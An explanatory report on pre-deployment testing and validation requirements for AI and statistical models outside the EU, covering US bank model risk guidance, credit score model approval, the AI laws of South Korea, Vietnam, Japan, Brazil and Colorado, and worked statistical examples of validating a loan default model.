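# Pre-deployment testing requirements for AI outside the European Union

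## What it means to require a test before deployment

Pre-deployment testing requirements oblige an organisation to examine an AI model or system before putting it to use. Outside the European Union, they are spread across many separate bodies of law and guidance. Bank supervisors, medical device regulators, road safety authorities and civil rights agencies have each written some, usually for purposes that predate AI, and US states have recently added laws on the most capable general-purpose models. These requirements differ widely in what they count as a test. One rule requires a company to produce a measured error rate, while another allows it to comply by writing a document without running the software.

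### A loan tool and the basic terms

Suppose a lender wants software to score loan applications. The *model* is the trained or statistical component that turns inputs into outputs. In this case it is a formula, fitted to several years of past loans, that takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default (failure to repay). The *system* is the model together with the software, data, instructions and people around it when it is in use, including the feed from the credit bureau, the cut-off at which the lender refuses a loan, and the loan officer who can overrule the result. *Deployment* is the first use on real people or decisions, or release to the public. The lender can run the tool on last year's closed applications without deploying it, but letting it advise on even one live application counts as deployment.

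Testing a model alone doesn't show who the full system will refuse, because the same model with a stricter cut-off turns away different people. Regulators also define "model" differently. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes simple arithmetic from its definition, as well as rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That definition would probably exclude a points table that a branch manager made up from experience, but it covers a regression fitted to past loans.

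*Validation* means checking that a model or system performs as intended for its intended use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates this from verification, which compares a product with its specification. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains that validation requires knowing the use case and the user. For example, a model may rank borrowers correctly across the whole country, as its vendor promised, but a lender whose customers are mostly seasonal farm workers still has to find out whether the ranking holds for them. The same document treats testing as one method among many and defines it as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for determining something measurable. Validation can also involve reading the model's design and questioning its assumptions. These definitions are not settled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework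 for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, still invited comment on what "testing" and "validation" mean, so anyone applying a rule should start from that rule's own definitions.

Banks validate models as part of *model risk management*, a financial institution's practices for limiting harm from wrong or misused models. These practices also include keeping an inventory of models, documenting them and monitoring their performance after launch. The definition includes misuse because, as the Federal Reserve points out, even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone applies it to the wrong task. An example would be using a scoring formula fitted to car loans for mortgages.

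The term *conformity assessment* was originally used for products. In this report it means a formal procedure showing that a product meets set requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, reprinted in NIST's *Conformity Assessment*, defines the term more broadly to include testing, inspection, validation and certification, and allows for a finding that the requirements are not met. The best-known conformity regime for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

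An *impact assessment* is a written analysis of whom a system may harm and how. For the loan tool, it might cover what happens to people the tool wrongly refuses and how they can contest the decision. It may or may not include tests.

An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests run by software, with fixed data, scoring and *pass marks*. The lender's suite could consist of several thousand old applications with known outcomes and a script that compares the tool's warnings with what happened. To pass, the tool might have to flag at least 85% of the loans that later defaulted and no more than 20% of those that borrowers repaid. Scoring is easy here because the outcome of each loan is on file. If the lender adds a chatbot that explains refusals to applicants, there are no recorded outcomes to score its explanations against, so a *grader* (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether each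 one passes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Four things a rule can demand

Before the lender may use its tool, a rule can demand any of the following:

- **A measurement of behaviour.** Someone runs the tool and records what it does, with or without a pass mark.
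- **A written assessment.** Someone sets out the tool's purpose, likely effects and safeguards.
- **A record or disclosure.** The lender keeps documents for an inspector, or tells applicants or the public something about the tool.
- **An approval.** A person or body with the power to refuse agrees to the tool's use.

A company can test a tool, assess its likely impact, disclose its use or approve it without doing the other three. A lender's data team can measure that a scoring tool flags 88% of bad loans without anyone considering who gets refused. A compliance officer can write a careful assessment of the likely effect on older applicants without running the model. A notice on the lender's website that it uses automated scoring is accurate even if the scores are worthless. A credit committee can approve the tool based only on the vendor's brochure. Someone judging compliance therefore has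 to check which of the four the rule requires, because evidence that the lender did one doesn't show that it did another.

Some rules combine all four, including one on loan scoring. eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019, text of July 2026) is a federal regulation that applies to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from US lenders. If either company requires a credit score as a condition of buying a loan, the score must come from a model it has approved under the regulation. The company must first statistically test the model's accuracy on mortgages it has bought. In the initial round, a model had to meet the company's benchmark; in any later round, it must be more accurate than the model already required. It must also stay accurate at two or more points in the economic cycle. A model that passes then undergoes a broader assessment, which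 covers fair lending, costs and competition. The company then submits its proposed decision to its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and must notify the public if the model is approved.

Approval can come years before deployment. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), two new models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, exceeded the thresholds and won approval in October 2022. Lenders could not deliver loans with VantageScore 4.0 scores until a limited rollout in April 2026, and all approved lenders gained access only on 9 September 2026. As of 2 October 2026, FICO 10T was approved but still not usable. The regulation also lets the companies try out a model before it is approved, in a pilot programme that the agency has reviewed.

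### Who does the testing

*First-party testing* is done by the organisation that makes or uses the system, and *third-party testing* by an independent outsider. If the lender's own analysts run the suite, the testing is first-party. It is also first-party if the vendor that built the model runs the suite, even though the vendor wants to sell the model and the lender wants its loans repaid. Consultants hired by the lender are harder to classify. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places contracted evaluators in the middle of a spectrum of independence and calls them "second-party".

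Outside testers tend to be more credible than a company's own, but they have less access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements can draw on inside knowledge but involve a conflict of interest, while independent assessors often see too little to judge the risk. They argue for outside auditors with deep access to confidential information. Their best evidence comes from tests that British and American government institutes ran on new models before release, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This evidence supports outside testing by bodies with good access more strongly than it supports outside testing in general. For example, a consultant who sees only the loan tool's final scores may well miss an error that the lender's analysts would find in the data.

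Rules differ on how independent the tester should be. Under the credit score regulation, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac may do the testing, or may select or approve an independent third party to do it. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation. But it also wants critics with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to force changes.

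### How binding the rule is

The same test can be optional for one organisation and a condition of doing business for another. The levels of legal force are easiest to distinguish by what happens to the lender if it skips the test.

Voluntary frameworks are the least binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced draft practices for testing language models. An organisation that ignores them faces no direct legal consequence, although a customer can write such a framework into a contract.

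Supervisory guidance carries more force. In it, an agency that inspects firms describes what it regards as sound practice. The current US guidance on bank models sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve adds that non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices, so a bank that skips validation runs that risk.

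A recommended standard, such as China's standard for generative AI services, is an official technical text that firms are not formally required to follow. However, a regulator may use it to judge whether a firm has met a broader legal duty.

Statutes and the regulations made under them bind directly, but they do not always require a test. Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, forbids lenders from disadvantaging applicants because of race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, but it does not generally require lenders to test scoring tools. It does require validation under an exception that lets lenders use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound, validated scoring system, as the Federal Reserve (2010) explained. Even then, under eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), in the Federal Reserve's version as of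 July 2026, a lender that obtains a system from someone else and lacks the loan history to validate it can use the system first and validate it once enough history has accumulated, as it must.

Under a licensing requirement, the strictest kind, use is unlawful until an authority permits it. The credit score regulation works in much the same way for the two mortgage companies.

A legally binding rule can be less technically detailed than a voluntary one. For example, a statute may require only a public notice, while a recommended standard specifies the number of test questions and the score to reach.

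### Where the rules come from

Two of the older sources of testing requirements are product safety and bank supervision. Cars, aircraft and food have long faced independent scrutiny, though Brundage and colleagues note that in many cases it began only after major disasters. Rules for medical devices and vehicles extend this scrutiny to products containing AI, mainly to establish whether the product will injure someone. Bank supervisors worry about losses and bad financial decisions. US regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a validation based on it will mainly test whether a loan tool predicts default.

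Discrimination law concerns how the same tool affects applicants, and a model that predicts default very well can still violate it. The newest source is concern about general-purpose models. The older approaches fit these models badly because millions of people use them for coding, medical questions and homework, so there is no single intended use to validate against, as there is for a loan tool. Testers instead examine what such a model could help someone do if misused, such as carry out a cyberattack, and how it behaves when nobody intends harm. Government institutes began testing some of these models before release by agreement with the developers, and US state laws on *frontier models*, general-purpose models above a legal threshold of training computation, have since added legal duties.

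### Reading a test result

Whoever sets the rule or runs the test, the result is usually a percentage from a limited number of cases. A different set of cases would have given a slightly different percentage, and this variation is called *sampling error*. Suppose the lender draws 400 defaulted loans at random from its files and the tool flags 352 of them, or 88%. That is above the pass mark of 85%, but a different sample might have put the tool below it.

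A *confidence interval* gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.88$ and $n = 400$, the square root is about 0.016 and the margin is about 3.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 84.8% to 91.2%. The measured value is above the pass mark, but a true rate just under 85% is still compatible with the data. If the lender had tested 1,600 loans and again found 88%, the interval would run from 86.4% to 89.6%, entirely above the mark, because testing four times as many cases halves the margin. The "95%" means that if the lender repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

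Rules often don't specify whether the measured value or the lower end of its confidence interval must meet the threshold. The credit score regulation, for instance, requires a new model to be "more accurate" than the old one but sets no margin or confidence level. A tester should decide in writing which one to use before seeing any results.

The formula does not work when failures are very rare. If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. When there are no failures in $n$ trials, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly $3/n$, so the chatbot's true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

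The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask each question more than once. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives 1,000 answers but only 100 distinct questions, so using $n = 1{,}000$ in the formula makes the interval too narrow for any claim about questions outside the set. Statisticians have better tools for such data, including generalised linear mixed models. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

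A confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. The lender's files show repayment only for people who received a loan, but the new tool will also have to score applicants like those the lender rejected.

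## Finding out which testing duties apply

Few AI laws have a section headed "testing". A duty to test can follow from a definition, an annex to a decree or a term such as "conformity assessment". Even a long law about AI safety may contain no such duty. It helps to ask the same six questions about every text.

### Six questions for any legal text

1. *What object does the text cover?* It may be a model, a system, a physical product or a type of decision. Vietnam classifies systems, for example, so the same model can carry heavy duties in one product and almost none in another.
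2. *What triggers the duty?* Common triggers are first use, sale, a major change to the system and a threshold of training computation. Dates matter too, since many texts give existing systems extra time. A duty that only recurs every year may not hold up a launch.
3. *Does the text order a test, or only an assessment or disclosure?* Only a test has to involve running the software. The verb matters as much as the noun: a company that "shall" test has an obligation, while one that "shall endeavour" to test has something closer to advice.
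4. *Who must do it?* The duty may fall on the developer, the seller or the organisation using the system, and some texts require an outsider. The labels don't carry over from one country to the next.
5. *Is there a pass mark?* If the law has none, a technical standard that it refers to might. If neither does, the company has to choose a threshold itself and be ready to defend it.
6. *What happens if nobody does it?* Using the system may be unlawful, the company may owe a fine, or a regulator may first have to order a correction.

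The rules that determine which testing duties apply are often spread over several documents. A legislature passes a statute, the government adds detail by decree, and a ministry later publishes a list or a method. Someone who reads only the statute can get the wrong answer, and probably will in Vietnam.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the news agency AJP reported that day. It applies to businesses that develop and provide AI and to businesses that build AI into their own products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these two categories don't match the "provider" and "deployer" of EU law. Two parts of the act are relevant to testing.

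One part of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation) concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in a listed area. The list includes hiring, loan screening and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add other areas by decree. A business must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

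If the product is high-impact, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, user protection, human oversight and documents that show all this. None of these is a test. Articles 30 and 35 are closer to testing requirements, since under them businesses should try to have high-impact AI verified or certified beforehand and to assess its effect on basic rights. The article titles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's version suggest a difference in force, as Articles 31 and 32 are each an "obligation", while Article 30 is "support" for verification and certification. A company that makes no serious effort is unlikely to face a penalty for that alone, but it may lose government customers because public bodies must give priority to products that have had an impact assessment.

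The other part is a safety duty for systems trained with very large amounts of computation. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, businesses must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister, who decides on the detailed method. Assessing the risks of such a model probably requires testing it, but the act itself doesn't specify any test or score, and developers don't need the minister's approval before release.

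According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the science minister has overall responsibility for enforcement. The minister can investigate a breach of either duty and order the business to correct it. A business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Vietnam

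Vietnam has the strictest general statute of the four discussed here, though it applies to a short list of systems. Article 13 of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk system before it goes into service and again after significant changes. This duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer*, which uses the system in its work, has separate monitoring and oversight duties. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a high-risk system as one that could cause significant harm to, among other things, life, health or legitimate rights and interests.

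Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, in practice replaces that broad definition with a list. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal column by Nam Dương in the newspaper Lao Dong, reproduces the key article, under which a system is high-risk if it appears on a list that the Prime Minister issues. The decree applies to models only where they are components of a specific system.

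The list came into effect on 15 August 2026. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets out its 46 entries, 31 of which concern transport, mostly aviation. The rest are in education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking and court proceedings. Many apply only when the system acts without human approval. For example, AI that grants credit is on the list only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A lender can therefore take its scoring tool off the list by having an officer approve each loan, though the officer may not really examine the applications.

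For 40 of the 46 entries, the provider may assess its own system or hire a recognised body to do it. The other six require outside certification. These include robots that treat a patient's body without a professional confirming each adjustment, and software that cuts off benefits on suspicion of fraud. The split doesn't follow physical danger very closely, since self-driving vehicles are in the self-assessment group.

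It is unclear whether the assessment has to include a test. The statute defines it as verification that a system meets the requirements of Article 14, which cover risk management, data quality, technical records, human oversight and transparency. None of them sets an error rate. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* reports that the draft decree of February 2026 provided for technical testing as well as examination of the file. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) says only that, under the final decree, the provider carries out the assessment on the basis of its technical documentation. The law firm added in May that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) still listed guidance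 on assessment methods as pending. A provider of a listed system should plan to run tests, because without them it would struggle to show that its risk controls work. But it will have to choose the tests and pass marks itself unless a technical regulation for its product supplies them.

A provider that skips the assessment can't lawfully put the system into service, at least after the transition ends. Systems already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other fields. The decision also gives systems that start operating within six months of that date until 1 March 2027. A listed system launched in December 2026 can therefore apparently begin operating before its assessment is finished, even though the statute makes the assessment a precondition.

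The statute allows administrative and criminal sanctions but doesn't give amounts. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports that violations in the digital technology industry will carry fines of up to 200 million dong (under US$10,000) from 22 December 2026. That industry has its own statute, so the fines may not apply to violations of the AI law, and a provider would need to check the decree. Passing the assessment doesn't rule out liability for damages. If a properly managed high-risk system still causes harm, the deployer generally has to compensate the victim and can then seek the money from the provider.

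### Japan and Brazil

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since 1 September 2025, requires no pre-deployment testing and sets no penalties. It mostly covers research, national strategy and government coordination. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. A company that sells AI in Japan may still have to test it under product law, as makers of medical devices do.

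Brazil's Bill 2338, as the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, would require those who develop or use high-risk AI systems, including systems that screen job candidates, to test those systems for reliability and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of turnover per violation. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, which can amend it. It creates no duties unless it becomes law, so a company can check its stage in the Chamber's records before spending money on compliance.

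| | South Korea | Vietnam | Japan | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 22 January 2026 | In force since 1 March 2026; list since 15 August 2026 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | Bill; Senate vote December 2024 |
| Object | High-impact AI; systems above 10^26 training operations | 46 listed types of system | AI in general | High-risk systems |
| Trigger | Offering the product; crossing the compute threshold | First use or significant change | None for testing | Introduction or use |
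| Test ordered? | No specific test; risk assessment above the threshold | Conformity assessment; test methods unsettled | No | Yes |
| Who | AI businesses | Provider; outside certifier for six types | Nobody | Developers and users |
| Pass mark | None in the act | None in the statute | None | None in the bill |
| If not done | Correction order, then fine | No lawful use after the transition; sanctions | No penalty | Fines |

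### How Colorado dropped its impact assessments

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions about people, then replaced it before it had any practical effect. The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. Businesses using these systems would have had to run a risk management programme and, at least once a year, write an impact assessment covering the foreseeable risks of discrimination and the metrics they used to judge performance. Developers would have had to describe how they had evaluated a system before offering it. These duties implied testing, but the act didn't specify which tests to run or what result was good enough.

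Businesses objected to the act from the start. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* records their criticism of the broad risk management duties and the impact assessments. Start-ups especially feared the cost, and many companies found the duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination too vague to plan for. Governor Jared Polis shared some of these doubts. When he signed the act in May 2024, he complained that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to revise it. They first postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026.

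Consumer and labour groups defended the act, arguing that rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part and never see how it treated everyone else. Only the vendor and the employer have the data that would reveal a pattern, so the groups argued that the duty to look for one should fall on them. This seems right for testing, because even an applicant who can spot a wrong date in her own file can't tell from one rejection that the software marks down women. The complaint about vagueness also has merit, since a company could have met much of the 2024 act with careful paperwork. Legislators could have answered that complaint by defining a test, but they removed the assessment instead.

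On 27 April 2026, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act during a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May (Holland & Knight, 2026). It had broad support from both parties (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old one was due to start. On the text alone, the old duties might have applied during those six months, so the court's order mattered even after the signing.

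As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require testing, audits or impact assessments. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions on jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services, with exceptions for some sectors. A developer must give its customers a statement of intended uses, training data categories, known limitations and instructions for human review. A business that uses the technology must tell people so beforehand. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Both the developer and the business must keep records for at least three years.

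Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to correct a fixable violation before taking action, although knowing or repeated violators can lose that chance. The act also requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, so anyone checking compliance needs to read those too.

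The act requires developers to disclose only "known" limitations, which gives them a reason not to test, since a developer that never tests will know of fewer. Liability for discrimination gives them a reason to test. In discrimination cases, the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and user, and it voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's own discrimination. Complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. A developer that has measured how its product treats different groups is much better placed to find a problem before a claimant does.

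### A CV-ranking product in three markets

Suppose a company in Singapore sells software that reads CVs and ranks candidates for recruiters. The company wants to launch the software in South Korea, Vietnam and Colorado in January 2027.

South Korean law does not require a test before launch. According to Anguk Law Offices, the act still applies to the vendor because it covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Hiring is a listed area, and a ranking that decides who gets an interview can significantly affect a person's rights, so the vendor should treat the product as high-impact or ask the ministry for confirmation. The vendor then needs the risk plan, explanations, human oversight and documents, and should make a real attempt to get certified and carry out an impact assessment. An employer that only uses the software for its own hiring doesn't clearly fit either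 category of business in the act.

Vietnam does not require a test either, because no entry on the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems concerns hiring. The statute alone would suggest otherwise, since software that wrongly ranks good candidates low could well harm their "legitimate rights and interests". The vendor must still classify the product before use. If the software also chats with candidates who may not realise it is a machine, it is probably medium-risk, and the vendor has to prepare a classification file and notify the science ministry before launch. If the vendor later adapts the same model to mark school exams and officially rank pupils, the new system is on the list and needs a conformity assessment.

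In Colorado, too, the vendor can launch without a test. A ranking that affects who gets hired materially influences an employment decision, so the disclosure duties apply from 1 January. The vendor supplies the documentation, and the employer gives notice, explains rejections and offers human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and must look at the relevant evidence, such as the CV, rather than default to the ranking. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants should decide who will do these reviews before it starts using the product.

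The answer would change if the vendor won a customer in New York City, which requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses a tool like this one.

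## Validating a bank's model before first use

Banks used statistical models long before AI laws existed, and their supervisors have written more than most legislators about how to check such models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), jointly issued SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. A bank's validation policy needs revision if it still cites either older text.

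### Which models the US guidance covers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A loan-scoring tool fits this definition whether it is a regression or a machine-learning model built from thousands of decision trees. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as moving money, saying both are novel and changing quickly.

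How much checking a model needs depends mainly on its *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the use is, and models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. A default model for an $8 billion mortgage book is clearly material, while a model that predicts who will open a marketing email probably isn't. For an immaterial model, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

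The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks are exempt only if they have no significant exposure to model risk, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A $4 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app, with a machine-learning model making most of the decisions, shouldn't assume its size exempts it.

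Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In that case, they call it sound practice to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected within the bank about them, and add controls. For example, if interest rates jump and a bank's old model stops working, the bank might use a new one before validating it, but only for loans under $20,000 and with a loan officer reviewing every refusal. The guidance sets no time limit on such an exception, so the bank should set a date for finishing the validation.

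SR 26-2 is supervisory guidance, so it is not enforceable in itself. It contains no pass marks. It mentions a bank's "established performance thresholds", but the bank has to choose them.

### What validators look for

Validators examine a model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for the intended use. They also do *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Before first use there are no live results, so they test the model on past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, which is called *back-testing*.

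A validator needs to examine how a model works as well as back-test it, because a model can predict the past well for a reason that no longer holds. For example, a model may have learned that borrowers at one branch rarely default, when the real cause was a large local factory that has since closed. Back-testing on older loans would show excellent results. A reviewer who asked why the branch code mattered so much would have a better chance of finding the problem. This kind of review is harder with very complex models, and the agencies suggest that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

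The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, meaning critical review throughout the model's life by experts with enough independence and standing to get faults fixed. Anyone assessing this at a bank can ask for the validators' past findings and what the developers changed in response. A team that has reviewed 60 models and never delayed or altered one probably lacks standing, though its developers may have done unusually good work.

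A bank that buys a model still has to consider validation. Vendors often keep their code, data and methods secret, but the agencies think the same principles apply and allow either the bank or an outside party to validate the model. The bank should learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, and then track the model's performance. Despite the secrecy, the bank can test the model by having the vendor score several thousand old applications and comparing the scores with the bank's own repayment records. The bank should first ask whether the vendor trained the model on any of those loans, because that would make the results look too good.

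### Validating a default model step by step

Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts whether a personal loan will default, meaning become 90 days overdue, within 12 months. The developers fitted it to loans made from 2019 to 2023, and the validators start work in December 2026. SR 26-2 mentions most of the methods below but doesn't prescribe a sequence or a score.

The validators first check the data. They compare the number of loans in the development file with the number in the bank's ledger, trace a sample back to the original applications, and look for missing values, outliers and inconsistent definitions. They also look for information that the bank would not have had when it made the loan. For example, a field that records collection calls predicts default very well because the calls start after a borrower misses a payment. A model that uses this field will do well in tests on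 old data but fail on new applicants, for whom the field is always empty.

The next step is an *out-of-sample test*, which uses loans that the developers held back from fitting, say a random 30%. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the AUC is 0.85 on the loans used for fitting but 0.70 on those held back, the model has partly fitted patterns peculiar to the first group. When one borrower has several loans, all of them should go into the same group, or the model will be tested on borrowers whose other loans were used to fit it.

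The held-back loans come from the same years as the rest, so they can't show whether the model still works when conditions change. An *out-of-time test* uses loans from a later period, which here can be those made from January 2024 to November 2025, since all of them have had a full year to default. If the bank granted payment holidays during part of 2019–2023, some struggling borrowers will look like good ones in the development data, and the later loans may reveal the error. If the developers adjust the model after seeing these results, they must not report a second run on the same loans as an independent test.

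*Sensitivity analysis* shows how much the output depends on individual inputs and assumptions. The validators might raise every applicant's income by 10% and check that predicted risk generally falls. They might also add one missed payment to each file. If that raises a typical applicant's predicted risk from 2% to 9%, an error in the credit bureau's feed could cause many wrong refusals. They might also refit the model without one year of data to test whether its results depend on that year.

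They then compare it with a simpler model, such as a regression with five inputs, fitted to the same loans. If the complex model has an AUC of 0.78 on the later loans and the regression has 0.77, the gain may not justify a tool that is harder to explain and maintain. If the complex model does better than the regression on the random held-back loans but worse on the later ones, it has probably learned patterns specific to 2019–2023.

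A model can rank borrowers well and still get the level of risk wrong. Doubling every predicted probability leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a bank that sets its interest rates by the doubled figures will overcharge. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual default rates. Validators should check it within bands of risk as well as overall. Suppose the model gives 2,500 borrowers a 1% risk and another 2,500 a 3% risk, for a total of 100 expected defaults. If 50 borrowers in each band default, the total is right, but the model has failed to separate safer borrowers from riskier ones.

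Whether the model's errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants is a question for fair-lending tests, which have their own methods.

### When 130 loans default instead of 100

Suppose the model gives each of 5,000 loans a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 100 defaults, and 130 occur. If the prediction is right and the loans default independently of each other, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of

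$$\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)}=\sqrt{5{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.98}\approx 9.9$$

The excess of 30 is therefore about three standard deviations. If the model were correct, 130 or more defaults would occur in only about two of every thousand such tests, so this result looks like strong evidence that the model underestimates risk.

Loan defaults are correlated, however, because a recession, a rise in interest rates or the closure of a large employer affects many borrowers at once. Suppose the long-run average is 2%, but the true rate is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. The bank should expect 125 defaults in a bad year, and 130 would be unremarkable. Across good and bad years, the standard deviation is about 27 rather than 9.9, so the excess of 30 is only about 1.1 standard deviations.

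If any two loans have the same correlation $\rho$ between their defaults, the general formula is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

In the example with good and bad years, $\rho$ is only about 0.0013. Such a small link between any two borrowers would be very hard to notice, but 5,000 loans form about 12.5 million pairs, and together they multiply the variance by more than seven.

Testing more loans from the same year barely helps. With 50,000 loans and 1,300 defaults, the formula for independent loans would put the excess at nearly ten standard deviations. After allowing for differences between good and bad years, it is still only about 1.2 standard deviations, because all the loans went through the same year. The validators need loans from more than one point in the economic cycle, as the credit score regulation for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac requires.

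Clustering makes the test less conclusive, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. The validators can check whether the extra defaults are concentrated in one group of loans. If most come from loans sold through one broker, the economy is an unlikely explanation. The interpretation also depends on what the 2% was meant to be. If it was a long-run average, one bad year is weak evidence against it. If it was a forecast for that year, based on expected unemployment, the validators can rerun the model with the actual unemployment rate. A prediction close to 130 would suggest that the economic forecast was wrong and the model's treatment of borrowers was reasonable.

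The bank could also recalibrate the model by raising the predicted rate to 2.6%. That would fit these 5,000 loans perfectly, so the bank would need different loans to test the correction. Meanwhile, it could approve the model with a cap on lending or a safety margin in its loss estimates.

### Canada, Britain and Singapore

Canada's rules will be broader and firmer. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI. OSFI's *Backgrounder* notes that the guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling technique and doesn't apply to pension plans.

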